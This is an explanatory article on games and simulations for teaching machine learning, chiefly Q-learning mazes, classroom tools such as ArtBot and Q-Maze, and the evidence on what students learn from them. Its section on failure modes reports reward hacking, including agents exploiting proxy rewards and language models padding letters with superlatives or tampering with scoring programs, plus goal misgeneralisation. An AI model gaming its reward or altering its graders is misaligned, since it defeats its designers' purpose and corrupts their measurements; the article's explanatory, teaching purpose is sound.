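# Games and simulations for teaching machine learning concepts and failure modes

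## Reinforcement learning, its failures and the kinds of game that teach them

Games and simulations for teaching machine learning are programs, board games and classroom activities that show how computer systems learn from data or experience. In some, the player trains a simple program with rewards. In others, the player acts out the learning procedure, feeds a program misleading examples or runs an imaginary AI company. Some show how these systems go wrong. In *Game-Based Learning for AI Education*, Li and Liu give the usual reason for using games in schools: younger students struggle with the abstract concepts, and a game gives them something to interact with.

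Machine learning is the part of AI in which a program's behaviour comes from examples or experience instead of rules written by a programmer. Its three main branches are supervised learning, reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Draft guidance from AI for K-12, a US initiative, covers the differences between them in grades 9 to 12, according to *Teaching Reinforcement Learning and Humanoid Robotics to High-School Students* (2026). What follows deals mainly with supervised and reinforcement learning.

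### An agent in a small maze

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses rewards to train an agent, the program or character that acts and learns. The agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that lead to more reward, without being told which action would have been right. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the process as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of its current state and takes one of the actions available there. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state.

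A maze of 25 squares is enough to show all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes one for undergraduates that runs in a web browser. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-right. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are moves up, down, left and right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10 and falling into one of two pits gives −10; either ends the attempt. Every other move gives −0.1, so a shorter route to the goal scores higher. A move into a wall or off the grid also gives −0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. The shortest route takes eight moves, so the best possible total is 7 × (−0.1) + 10 = 9.3.

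The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to what the agent does or reaches. An episode is one attempt, from the start to the goal or a pit. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a maze this small, one can draw the whole policy as an arrow in every square.

An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best can get stuck with the first tolerable route it finds, so it needs to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain. The agent in Jueng's maze uses a common method. It picks a direction at random with probability ε, which is 0.3 unless the student changes it, and otherwise takes the direction with the highest estimate so far. If ε is 0, the agent sticks to its early habits, and if ε is 1, it wanders at random however much it has learned.

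### The Q-learning update

The estimates come from Q-learning, an RL algorithm that keeps, for each situation and action, an estimate of the total future reward. In the maze that makes 25 × 4 = 100 numbers, few enough to fit on one screen. After every move the agent corrects one of them:

Q ← Q + α[r + γ max Q′ − Q]

Q is the old estimate for the action just taken, r is the reward that followed, and max Q′ is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new state. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. Together, r + γ max Q′ gives a new estimate of the action's value, and the bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate toward the new one.

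Suppose the agent moves to a square where the best next action already has an estimate of 10. The move itself brings no reward, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the old estimate for the move is 0. The fresh guess is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the gap is 9 and the estimate rises by half of that, to 4.5. When the agent makes the same move again, the gap is 4.5, so the estimate rises by 2.25 to 6.75. A third visit raises it to 7.875. As long as the neighbouring value stays at 10, the estimate keeps approaching 9.

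McGill University's *More on Q-learning* (2026) describes the rest of the procedure. The programmer fills the table with arbitrary starting values, except for the states that end an episode, which are set to zero. In each episode, the agent chooses an action, observes the reward and the new state, applies the update, and repeats until the episode ends.

In Jueng's experience of teaching in Thailand, students find it hard to understand how value spreads back from the goal. On the first success, only the last move before the goal gains a high estimate. In a later episode, the move before that one gains some value too, because max Q′ is no longer zero there, and value spreads back towards the start one square per visit. With γ at 0, this cannot happen, and only the squares next to the goal ever gain a high estimate. Arrows that gradually line up into a path don't show this process, so the tool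 prints the formula with the current numbers filled in after every step.

Jueng checked the tool against an exact solution of the maze. Over ten runs of 50,000 episodes, the learned best action was optimal in an average of 98.5% of the squares that don't end an episode. The errors were in squares far from the start that the agent rarely visited. This is good evidence that the tool teaches the algorithm correctly, but Jueng left classroom trials for later, so there is no evidence yet that students learn it.

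### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples already labelled with the right answer. *Games for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Education*, by Giannakos, Voulgari and colleagues, reviews tools that teach this, including PopBots, a platform for preschool children. In one PopBots activity, children train a model to tell healthy food from unhealthy food. The program adjusts itself to one set of labelled examples, the training data, and the developer then checks it on another set, the test data, which it has not met before. Keeping the two sets separate guards against overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new examples suffers. A program that had only memorised its training pictures would score perfectly on them and badly on the test pictures. The same check can miss bias in the data. If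 nearly all the healthy food in the collection is green, the program may end up sorting by colour, and test pictures from the same collection will not reveal this. *Learn to Machine Learn via Games in the Classroom*, by Zammit, Voulgari and colleagues (2022), points out that biases in algorithms and their training data shape the online services that children use every day, usually without knowing that the algorithms exist.

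### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

An RL agent can fail by being bad at its task, as every beginner's agent does. Designers of safety games are interested in odder failures, in which the agent is good at the wrong thing.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means getting high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is difficult, the agent collected the reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face was on top.

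The learning algorithm worked correctly here. Krakovna and colleagues note that someone who only wants to test algorithms should be pleased with such a result, since the agent found a new way to reach the stated objective. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. If a teaching game's agent is too weak, then, players may never see the failure that the game was meant to show. One common source of loopholes is the extra rewards that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. In one boat-racing game, for example, the agent circled for bonuses instead of finishing the race.

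*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues that compares the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent receives. The proxy is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. For example, one agent might flip the block every time, while a clumsier one stacks it properly on one attempt in three. A flipped block and a stacked block earn about the same height reward, so the first agent scores higher on the proxy, but anyone who wants a tower would prefer the second. The definition concerns only the two reward functions, so a proxy can be hackable before anyone has trained an agent.

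Reward hacking also occurs in current language models. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of test cases, includes a recommendation letter whose score depends partly on the number of positive words, so a model can raise the score by adding superlatives instead of evidence. The term also covers tampering with the program that does the scoring, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining such different mechanisms into a single rate.

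Goal misgeneralisation happens when a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, after training in which the wrong and intended goals led to the same behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, but in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese usually require the same moves. When the cheese is later somewhere else, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner runs there skilfully and ignores the cheese.

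Training may not correct this if the cheese is rarely away from the corner. If it lies elsewhere in one training maze out of a thousand, and a mouse can earn at most 1 in any maze, then ignoring the cheese lowers the average score by at most 0.001. A training process that stops at a nearly optimal score can therefore stop while the mouse still ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, and in their grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly drawn mazes produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods that select mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score did better, though not always.

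*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes failures caused by a faulty reward function from those like the mouse's, where the agent ends up with an undesired goal even though the reward function is correct. Someone judging a game can tell the two apart by checking the score at the moment of failure. The block-flipping agent is collecting its reward, while the mouse in the empty corner gets none. Fixing the block-flipping problem takes a better reward function, whereas the mouse's problem calls for more varied mazes.

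In practice the two failures are harder to separate. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so by that definition the mouse's monotonous mazes are also a specification error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an incorrect specification from one that leaves too much open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a single system can have both problems. The simple distinction is probably good enough for a beginner's game, as long as the game does not present the two failures as one.

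A more practical danger is that students mistake a lack of exploration for either of these failures. In one of Jueng's exercises, students change the pit reward from −10 to +5 and watch the agent dive into the pits. With γ at 0.95, the nearest pit is worth about 4.0 from the starting square and the goal about 6.4, so the best policy still goes to the goal. The agent dives because it has not explored enough to find this out, although its behaviour looks like the result of a bad reward function. When students raise the pit reward to +20, the pit is worth almost 17 and diving becomes the best policy. The agent behaves similarly in both cases, so students can tell them apart only by comparing its behaviour with the best policy under the rewards they have set.

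### Forms of game and the player's role

The word "game" covers several things in this field. A game in the strict sense gives the player a goal, rules and a way to do well or badly. A simulation, such as the 25-square maze, imitates a system so that the user can vary it, and it need not have a goal. An explorable is an interactive article in which readers change settings and immediately see the result, which the surrounding text explains. Teachers often call activities without computers "unplugged". In *AI Odyssey*, Ding describes a board game for families that needs neither a digital device nor a qualified teacher. Vandenberg, Goslen and colleagues made a card game for pupils aged 11 to 14 about embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. These forms overlap, because a board game is also an unplugged activity and a simulation becomes a game when someone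 adds a target to reach.

For a designer, what the player does is a more useful question than the form. Four roles cover most cases:

- As a trainer, the player supplies the rewards or the examples, and a program learns from them. ArtBot, the classroom game by Zammit and colleagues, works this way.
- As the learning system, the player stands in for the program. *Innovative Tangible Interactive Games for Enhancing Artificial Intelligence Knowledge and Literacy* (2025) presents classroom games in which primary-school pupils act as neurons, decision agents and learning models.
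- As an experimenter, the player changes the settings, the data or the inputs to find out what happens. Jueng's students export a record of every move their agent made and analyse it. In Hilke, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Breakable Machine*, pupils try to fool a model, with a display of the visual features it relies on and a class leaderboard.
- As a decision-maker, the player makes choices about an AI system or in place of one, and the game need not contain any machine learning. Universal Paperclips, which Giannakos and colleagues include in their review, casts the player as an AI that makes paperclips and ends when all the matter in the universe has become paperclips.

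A player's role affects what they are likely to notice. A trainer knows what the reward was for, and so can be surprised when the agent earns it in some other way. A player acting as the learning system may see only the numbers, in which case a loophole looks like any other good move. Neither necessarily sees how an estimate changes from step to step, which an experimenter can read off the screen. Decision-makers may learn nothing about algorithms, but they can face questions of purpose and pressure that a maze leaves out. Many games mix these roles. For example, a student who edits the rewards in Jueng's maze is partly acting as a trainer.

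### The size of the field

Zhan, Tong and colleagues (2024) made the broadest count, in *A systematic literature review of game-based learning in Artificial Intelligence education*. They found 125 papers reporting 133 studies and sorted the games by type.

| Type of game | Share of studies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 27.07% | 36 |
| Reasoning strategy | 23.31% | 31 |
| Robot | 18.05% | 24 |
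| Role-playing | 9.02% | 12 |
| Simulation | 6.77% | 9 |
| Other | 15.78% | 21 |

The game served as a teaching tool in 79% of the studies and as a competition in 9%. In the other 12%, students made the game themselves. Opinions and attitudes made up 53% of the effects that researchers measured and learning achievement only 24%, so the literature contains much more about whether students liked these games than about what they learned.

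Tu, Smith and colleagues (2026) present a narrower review in *Conceptualizing How to Design for AI Literacy through Game Artifacts*. It covers 45 papers and 48 artifacts, some of them games and others "gamified" systems, which add elements such as points to something that is not a game. They record each artifact's platform, AI topic, design elements and requirements for the player, and whether its code is open. They derive nine suggestions for designers from these records.

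It is harder to say how many of these games concern RL or the failures of AI. Zhan and colleagues categorize games by the kind of play, and a puzzle game can be about search, neural networks or rewards. Tu and colleagues record a topic for each artifact, but their summary gives no total for either subject. The older review by Giannakos and colleagues describes its 17 games and platforms one by one, so they can be counted by subject. None of the descriptions mentions reinforcement learning. The closest match is a set of tools that children use to teach a computer to play Flappy Bird, but the description does not name the method. Only Universal Paperclips is about an AI that pursues a bad goal, and the reviewers call it "not quite a game for teaching AI concepts". Several of the others, such as Scratch Jr. and LightBot, teach ordinary programming. Yet the reviewers single out reinforcement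 learning as one of the methods that games could introduce to schoolchildren.

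## Letting the player train an agent with rewards

Most tools that teach reinforcement learning make the player the trainer. The player chooses the rewards, starts the training, watches what the agent does, changes something and trains again. *Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026) describes existing tools in much the same way, as letting students influence what the agent learns by altering the learning process, mostly through the reward function. The player doesn't need a formula to do this. But the loop teaches little unless changing the settings has an effect the player can see. In ArtBot, a game with more than 2,000 recorded players, such changes often had no visible effect.

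### One round of ArtBot

In ArtBot, the classroom game by Zammit and colleagues, the player has a helper to find missing statues. The player first trains the helper to tell statues from paintings, a small example of supervised learning. The player labels photographs of 20 artworks, swiping left for a painting and right for a statue, and the program builds a decision tree from the labels. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, in this case about how many pixels of each colour a picture contains. The program then uses the tree to sort 20 new pictures.

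The tree scored 90% or more on its training pictures in 99% of sessions, but averaged only 67% on new pictures, where guessing would average about 50%. The game therefore shows overfitting clearly, though partly by accident. Zammit and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of training pictures, which they had limited because labelling is tedious. Players seem to have found it tedious anyway, since in 65% of games they pressed a button that labels everything automatically. The designers had hoped players would also mislabel pictures on purpose to see what happened. Ten users swapped all the labels, but hardly anyone else tried it, and the designers now think the game needs to prompt players to do so.

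Ten RL levels follow the labelling game. Each is a room with statues, spikes and an exit. The player first sets the rewards, from 1 to 5 for reaching the exit and from −5 to 5 for a statue or a spike. The player then sets the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the training time, which can be from 30 seconds to three minutes.

The agent then trains by Q-learning over many episodes, and the player can stop the training early if the agent doesn't seem to be improving. If the trained agent reaches the exit with at least one statue, the next level opens. The player can also change the settings and train again, usually to try to collect more statues.

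Choosing the rewards takes some thought because collecting one object can delay the reward for another. Suppose the exit is four moves away, while a detour collects a statue on the eighth move and reaches the exit on the fourteenth. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each move of delay. If the exit is worth 5 and the statue 4, going straight out is worth 5 × 0.9³ ≈ 3.6 and the detour is worth 4 × 0.9⁷ + 5 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 3.2, so a well-trained agent would leave the statue behind. If the player swaps the two rewards, the detour is worth 3.4 and going straight out 2.9. An agent can also miss the statue because it explored too little or trained too briefly, and this looks the same to the player, as it did with the pits in Jueng's maze.

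### What 2,222 players did

Zammit and colleagues logged 2,222 users who started the game between April 2021 and February 2022. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because a person who used two browsers could be counted twice. Over 90% played in a browser, without installing anything.

Of the players who began the labelling game, 82% finished it, and 74% of those who began the first RL level finished that level. Far fewer people went on to the later levels, although those who did usually completed them. The designers suspect that the levels were too alike to hold players' interest. That is plausible, but some classes may have run out of time. An RL level took 4.4 minutes on average and the labelling game 3.8, so the whole game lasts about 48 minutes. A class that played for only half a lesson would produce the same log data as one that got bored.

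The average rewards that players chose shifted between the early and the later levels:

| Object | Permitted reward | Early levels | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 1 to 5 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| Statue | −5 to 5 | about 3.5 | about 4.3 |
| Spikes | −5 to 5 | about −3 | as low as −4.2 |

Choices also varied less from the sixth level on. Zammit and colleagues take this as a sign that players had learned how rewards shape behaviour. They may be right, and valuing statues above the exit fits the calculation above. But the later averages come from the few players who remained, and they could have been choosing well from the start. Determining whether players learned would require following the same people from level to level.

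The learning settings show no such trend. Their values varied about as much in the later levels as in the early ones, although the designers expected players to find good values and keep them. The average learning rate was above 0.9 throughout, which is sensible. If a move always has the same result, a learning rate of 1 replaces the old estimate with the new one, and short training leaves little time for small corrections. Players may have chosen high rates for these reasons, or they may just have preferred high numbers.

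When players changed the settings and trained the agent again, the number of statues collected stayed the same in 73% of retries, rose in 17% and fell in 10%. These figures cover only retries in which the agent reached the exit both before and after the change. Zammit and colleagues suggest that the settings may give players too little control, or that the layout of the rooms may be at fault.

Some layouts were hard for the trained agents. Level 4 has more spikes than any other level, some of them on the direct path to the exit, and agents escaped only 44% of the time. In level 9 they always escaped but collected just 21% of the statues, because one statue is behind spikes and far from the exit.

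The number of statues is also a coarse measure, because it doesn't change if the agent finds a shorter or safer route after a retry. A player who gets the same number three times out of four has little reason to think that the settings matter. Very few players looked for an explanation in the optional information screens, and most of those who did opened them only in the first phase of each part, perhaps without realising that the text changed later.

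### What students and teachers said about it

Zammit and colleagues also surveyed 130 students, aged 14 on average, and 35 teachers. Three quarters of the students agreed that the game had helped them understand how AI works, and about as many found it fun. Of the teachers, 83% said it had helped them understand AI, and 89% expected it to help children.

Neither group took a knowledge test. The respondents had played for a few minutes, about the length of one level, at demonstrations and workshops. Zammit and colleagues acknowledge that the teachers had chosen to attend, so they probably already liked new tools. They call for interviews and tests before and after play to find out what players learn and which misconceptions they pick up.

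The complaints are more useful than the ratings. Nine students called the game slow, monotonous, time-consuming or boring, and six found it too complex or hard to understand. Seven teachers also mentioned complexity, and one setting that caused trouble was labeled "use experience". In two other comments, teachers instead asked for more variables to manipulate.

### Choosing the training instead of the reward

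*ARtonomous* (Dietz, Tarrow and colleagues, 2022) is an iPad app in which children aged 11 to 14 train a virtual car. The player draws a track, tests the car on it, looks for weaknesses and decides which track the car should practise on next, but doesn't set the rewards. The app can replay any training episode and show the car's path, where each episode ended and how much reward the car earned, so players can see improvements that a count like ArtBot's wouldn't show. They can also write short programs that run when the car reaches a chosen point, for example to stop and pick up a passenger.

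This design teaches players that an agent's skill depends on the situations in which it practised, a lesson ArtBot mostly leaves out. A car trained only on right turns has a similar problem to the mouse that always found its cheese in the same corner. But players cannot change the reward function, so they don't learn what a bad one does.

Fifteen children tried the app one at a time in 90-minute video sessions. All had programmed before and had some robotics experience, and seven joined through an email list for employees of a large technology company. They first watched a five-minute animation that explained RL through dog training. Then they received a partly trained school bus and had three chances to train it for a set route. Each time, they tested the bus, described its problem, drew a practice track, and chose one of seven ready-made tracks for most of the training. Afterwards they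 wrote code for the bus stops and answered questions.

Fourteen of the fifteen children said that the agent learns from rewards, penalties or experience, and eleven described it choosing actions and receiving rewards or penalties. Six gave a full account that included inputs, actions, rewards and improvement. The children also heard eight robot problems and said whether reinforcement learning or ordinary code suited each one better. They got 85% right, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

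They had more trouble connecting the idea to what they had just been doing. Thirteen said they had used RL to train a robot to navigate, but only six mentioned making tracks for a particular purpose, and only three mentioned the bus's problems, rewards or improvement. Four described their own trial and error with the code as reinforcement learning. When asked for a new example, one child suggested a pupil who does the homework after a teacher punishes them. The analogy is reasonable, but a child can come up with it without knowing how a program uses a reward.

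The most revealing question was about a new car that took a wide right turn well but failed when that turn led directly into a tight left turn. Every child proposed a useful practice track. Thirteen wanted a tight turn, but only two asked for one turn leading into another, which is where the car had failed.

Dietz and colleagues had no control group and asked the children about RL only at the end. At the start, they had asked what machine learning was, and six children said that it involved a machine getting better on its own. The later answers therefore show what children could say after an animation, an app and an hour and a half with a researcher, but not how much of that came from the app. The children rated their engagement at about 6 out of 7 and their wish to learn more about RL at 6.5.

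In *TrainYourSnakeAI*, Hinojosa, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on a larger group of 71 middle-school students, who set the parameters for an agent that learns to play Snake. Of the 50 students who had not known about RL, 30 could describe it adequately afterwards and the other 20 could not. Judging students' own descriptions is a better check than asking them whether the game helped.

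### How much to let the player change

A designer can take the controls away altogether. Vielsack and colleagues based Jumpy, developed mainly in Karlsruhe, on AI agents that learn to play Super Mario Bros. Pupils play a new platform game instead of training an agent, and have to work out its scoring as an agent would.

Two pupils share a computer and a score, and each moves a cup of hot chocolate around the screen. A player gets 10 points for a marshmallow of one colour and 5 for a marshmallow of the other, and loses 1 for every move. The pupils aren't told this, so they explore, work out what earns points, agree on a strategy and improve it using a display of their last and best runs. They then try it on other levels. Pupils can discover for themselves, for example, that a five-point marshmallow isn't worth a detour of more than five moves. They also find that someone else has decided what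 counts as playing well, so a pair who would rather race each other to the flag will get a poor score.

Vielsack and colleagues compared 38 pupils who had played Jumpy with 64 who had spent the same time in other computing workshops. All were 11 or 12 and filled in a questionnaire before and after. Familiarity with the terms "reward function", "agent" and "reinforcement learning" rose significantly more among the players than among the other pupils. However, the pupils rated their own familiarity, and the other workshops had nothing to do with AI, so the result may mean little more than that the players had recently heard the words. A test of their knowledge of how AI works is still to come.

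In the questionnaire, agreement with the statement that an AI that solves a task must understand it very well changed more among the players than in the comparison group. Vielsack and colleagues concluded that lessons should cover the differences between AI and human behaviour in more depth. Pupils who play the agent use logic and foresight that a simple learning program lacks, and the teacher has to explain this because it isn't clear from the game.

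*NeuRL* (Siegel, Kapoor and Rashidi, 2025) goes to the other extreme. This browser tool, meant for students from any background, has three RL algorithms and three control problems, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. Students can change the discount factor, the learning rate and the size of the neural network that stores the agent's estimates. The 111 university students who tried it in a 50-minute class found it easy to use, but they were taking a machine learning course. A 12-year-old would probably have needed more help with the same settings.

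With few settings, players can tell which change caused a result. ArtBot has six numbers to set, and a player who changes three of them before retrying learns almost nothing about the effect of any one. More settings allow real experiments and give advanced students something to do. One compromise is to let beginners change only the rewards and to unlock the learning settings later.

A game can offer many settings without showing players much of the learning process. *It's not Magic After All* criticises tools that do the computing on a remote service, because users cannot look inside to find out how the computer learns. It proposes building RL in Snap!, a block-based programming language, instead. ArtBot has plenty of settings but, unlike Jueng's maze, does not display changing estimates, so a player can adjust every setting without learning how any of them affects an estimate.

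Students would learn more from each run if they predicted its result first. *Teaching Reinforcement Learning and Humanoid Robotics to High-School Students* proposes a cycle in which each student predicts the effect of one change to the rewards. Pairs then train the agent and compare it with the original, and each partner explains whether the higher reward meant better behaviour. Even an unchanged result is informative, because the student expected a change.

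### Live training or prepared results

ArtBot's agent learns while the player waits. Properly training the bus in the ARtonomous study takes hours, so Dietz and colleagues prepared models in advance for the various orders in which a child might choose the seven tracks. They told the children that training on these tracks was very fast, then loaded the matching model and ran ten simulations to show as training replays.

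Prepared results are quick and dependable, and every player who makes the same choices gets the same agent. They also let a game use a stronger learning algorithm than a school tablet could run. However, the designer has to foresee every choice. Seven tracks and three rounds can require up to 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 models, and if players could set the reward freely, there would be too many to prepare. Players also can't discover a loophole that the designer hasn't already found, which is a serious drawback in a game about reward hacking.

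Live training has become more practical since then. NeuRL trains 256 agents at once on the computer's graphics chip, which cuts the average training time to under a couple of minutes while students watch every step. Students can pause training, move forward one frame at a time or freeze the network to see how the agent behaves when it stops learning. Where training takes longer, a teacher can run it between lessons, as in the humanoid-robot curriculum. Designers who use recordings should tell players at some point, or players will get a false idea of how long training takes.

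### A simulated agent or a physical robot

The obvious argument for simulation is that robots are expensive. In 2022, Dietz and colleagues listed robot kits at $149 to $549 each, so a class set of 12 would cost $1,788 to $6,588, not including the computers or tablets to control them. A simulated agent also never needs repair and can practise thousands of times.

A physical robot, however, can surprise students in ways that a simulation cannot. The same motor command moves it a different distance on carpet than on tile, so students see at once why a behaviour that worked in one place may fail in another. Robots also engage students, although the evidence for this is often thin. Tufts CEEO's *CEEO Graduate Work on AI* describes three one-hour remote sessions with high-school students, two of them built around a LEGO robot. It reports high engagement and satisfactory learning but gives no scores.

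The Tufts robot had to stop at a given distance. It began with a random running time and adjusted it using the difference between where it stopped and the target. The exercise is easy to follow, but this difference gives the size and direction of the correction, which a reward does not. A teacher using such an exercise should mention this, or students may think that rewards come with corrections.

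In the humanoid-robot curriculum, pairs of high-school students assemble a small open-source humanoid, train a walking policy in simulation and try it on the real machine. The parts cost just under $6,000 per robot, and the computing track alone takes eight three-hour sessions. When the robot falls over, the cause may be a faulty motor, an inaccurate simulation or a badly trained policy. Students therefore run a supplied walking policy first. If that works and their own does not, they can largely rule out the hardware.

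The published evaluation so far covers only the plan. Five experts rated the original version on a five-point scale. They gave it 4.6 for both teamwork and the integration of AI and robotics, but only 3.6 for assessment and 3.4 for how well students would communicate their technical reasoning. Ratings for motivation ranged from 1 to 5. Four of the five experts worried about the load on beginners, so the designers let students modify supplied code instead of writing the training algorithm themselves. The experts have not rated the revised plan. Students completed the course and got robots to walk, but the designers are keeping the data on what students learned for a separate study. They also warn that a walking robot doesn't prove that each student understood why it walks.

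Many teachers will want students to have some contact with a real machine without weeks of assembly, and two recent projects offer this. *Balancing Act* (Burman, Coney and colleagues, 2025) pairs a LEGO car with a simulated robot that balances a ball on a beam, and reports that students aged 13 to 16 came to understand basic RL concepts in a pilot. *AlphAI* (Absalon and Deneux, 2025) describes commercial software that trains physical robots in class and displays the details of the algorithm, including Q-learning.

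### Fixed levels or a world of the player's own

Fixed levels let a designer introduce one idea at a time and test each room in advance. They also let researchers compare players, which is how Zammit and colleagues found the trouble with levels 4 and 9. But players may have little left to discover once they have understood the first few rooms.

Making With Code's *Background* describes the opposite approach, used in a high-school computing course. Students write their own game, made of characters on a grid, and then use a tool called retro-gamer to train an agent to play it. Because they know the game thoroughly, they have a good chance of working out why the agent does something odd.

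Students also have to describe the game to the agent, including a list of the characters that can appear on the board. Any character missing from the list looks to the agent like an empty square, so if a student forgets to list the walls, the agent bumps into them. If the student corrects the list halfway through training, the tool stops and displays a message that the network's input has changed size. The student has to start again, which is annoying but shows that the old training no longer fits the new input.

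This freedom takes time, and students must be able to program. Making With Code concedes that students may become absorbed in the details of their game and still be unable to explain reinforcement learning, so it recommends discussion alongside the building. ARtonomous avoids the need to program by fixing the car, its actions and its rewards, while still letting children draw any track they like.

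Making With Code is evaluating retro-gamer with a stronger design than any of the trials above. All students have an ordinary lesson on RL and take a pretest. The researchers then randomly assign them to train an agent on their own game or not, and to discuss RL with a language model or not, which makes four groups. A week later, the students take another test. In one question, about a maze where only escaping counts, they have to explain what happens to training if the designer adds a reward for getting halfway.

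## Letting the player act as the learning system

In some activities, people carry out the learning procedure themselves. They are far slower than a computer but, unlike ArtBot's players, they work out the estimates by hand.

### Q-Maze

Reddig, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Unplugged*, describe a floor game called Q-Maze, which they used in an introductory AI course at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The teacher marks out a grid of between 3×3 and 5×5 squares and lays a whiteboard face down on each. The reward for reaching the square is in the middle of the board. Around the edge are the moves available from that square, each with its current Q-learning estimate. Each student makes one pass through the maze, which is one episode:

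1. The student turns over the board at the starting square and reads the available moves and their estimates.
2. A roll of a die decides whether to explore, by moving at random, or to take the move with the highest estimate.
3. The student turns over the board on the new square and reads the actual reward.
4. Using the Q-learning formula, the student corrects the estimate for the move just made.
5. The student turns the previous board face down again and continues until the episode ends or the moves run out.

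Each student starts with the numbers the previous one left, so the class trains the agent together by gradually filling in one table.

Reddig and colleagues designed the game for students who confuse the estimate with the reward. The board at each square has a fixed reward in the middle, and students write their estimates for the moves at the edges. Suppose the goal is worth 10, every other square is worth 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The first student to reach the goal writes a 5 beside the last move. A later student who arrives at the square before the goal finds a reward of 0 and an estimate of 5, so the move that led there is now worth 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25. If the student then steps onto the goal, the 5 becomes 7.5.

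The game also covers something lectures tend to leave out. Students often remember to take the move with the highest estimate in a finished table, but don't know what to do when every estimate is zero. Reddig and colleagues therefore want each student to walk once through a fresh grid and once through a nearly finished one, which requires several grids. They noticed that students on a fresh grid hoped for a die roll that would let them explore, and that later students preferred to follow the estimates.

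A teacher should choose the grid size carefully, because the rules allow only as many moves as the grid's length plus its width. On a 5×5 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, the shortest route takes eight of the ten moves, so a student can take only one step in the wrong direction and still reach the goal. If the goal holds the only reward, the early students have nothing to guide them. A student who chooses at random among the available moves has just under a 2% chance of reaching the goal in time, and after 40 such passes there is about an even chance that the whole table is still zero. On a 3×3 grid, the chance of reaching the goal is about 22% per pass. A class that uses a large floor grid needs a limit higher than length plus width.

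### The evidence for Q-Maze

Reddig and colleagues ran the game in summer 2025, in a course of about 40 students that had a similar activity in most sessions. Attendance was voluntary, and 75–80% of students were still coming at the end of the term, compared with fewer than 30% in earlier terms taught by lecture. These figures are for the whole course, not the game alone. The students also drew on their experience of the maze when they chose settings for a later programming project, but nobody tested whether they still confused rewards with estimates.

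*Teaching AI Interactively* (Reddig, Crutcher and Moon, 2026), a follow-up, compared a summer course of this kind with the spring lecture course, which had the same projects and exams. Summer students reported better attendance and rated the course more effective. They were also more likely to agree that the assignments measured what they knew, although the assignments were identical. Their ratings of how much they had learned were higher, but not significantly.

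Only about a quarter of the students answered the survey, including roughly a dozen from the summer course, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference in learning. It could also have shown differences unrelated to the activities, because the spring course had about 300 students in large lecture halls and the instructors may have differed in experience and style. Both groups took the same exams, so comparing their marks would have been more informative, but the study relies on the survey and eleven interviews.

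When the course was taught, the activities with rules that closely matched the mathematics worked best, which is the more useful finding for a designer. When a game simplified an algorithm too much, students sometimes couldn't connect what they had done with the formula. Q-Maze matches the mathematics closely because step 4 is the formula. Even so, Reddig and colleagues advise teachers to explain step by step how the game matches the algorithm instead of expecting students to see it.

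### Keeping human intelligence out of the game

A person in a maze has more information than a learning agent does. In earlier academic terms, Reddig and colleagues found that students couldn't understand how an agent makes decisions from one state at a time because they were looking at a diagram of the whole problem. Q-Maze uses face-down boards to hide the rest of the maze and a die to keep students from exploring only where they expect to find something.

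*A Virtual Maze Game to Explain Reinforcement Learning* (Coppens, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2019) gets a similar effect with fog. A player in a virtual-reality headset searches a maze for a treasure chest among empty ones, and can see only the current square and its exits. The player chooses where to go, while the computer calculates the estimates and displays them on the floor. It uses Q(λ), a relative of Q-learning that gives credit for a reward to a whole trail of recent moves. The game draws this trail as floating arrows. After several searches from different starting points, the floor gets greener towards the treasure.

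This is much quicker than writing on whiteboards, and the player can experience the whole course of learning in one session. However, players can follow the green squares without knowing where the colour comes from. Only one person can play at a time, while a moderator explains the algorithm to everyone else. Coppens and colleagues present the game as a demonstration and report no test of what players learned.

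A treasure hunt made by doctoral students at Oxford lets players use their full human intelligence. Cloete's *Treasure Hunt on a Desert Island* explains that the game is about the dilemma of exploration, which is when to look for something better and when to collect what one has already found. The player, usually a child aged 5 to 13, has a limited number of turns to dig up coins on an island divided into squares. A hidden rule determines where the coins are, and the instructions in Cloete's *Reinforcement Learning as a Treasure Hunt* reveal it. Each game randomly selects one type of landmark. There is always a coin under a landmark of that type, and the other coins lie in the eight squares around it, in the same arrangement every time.

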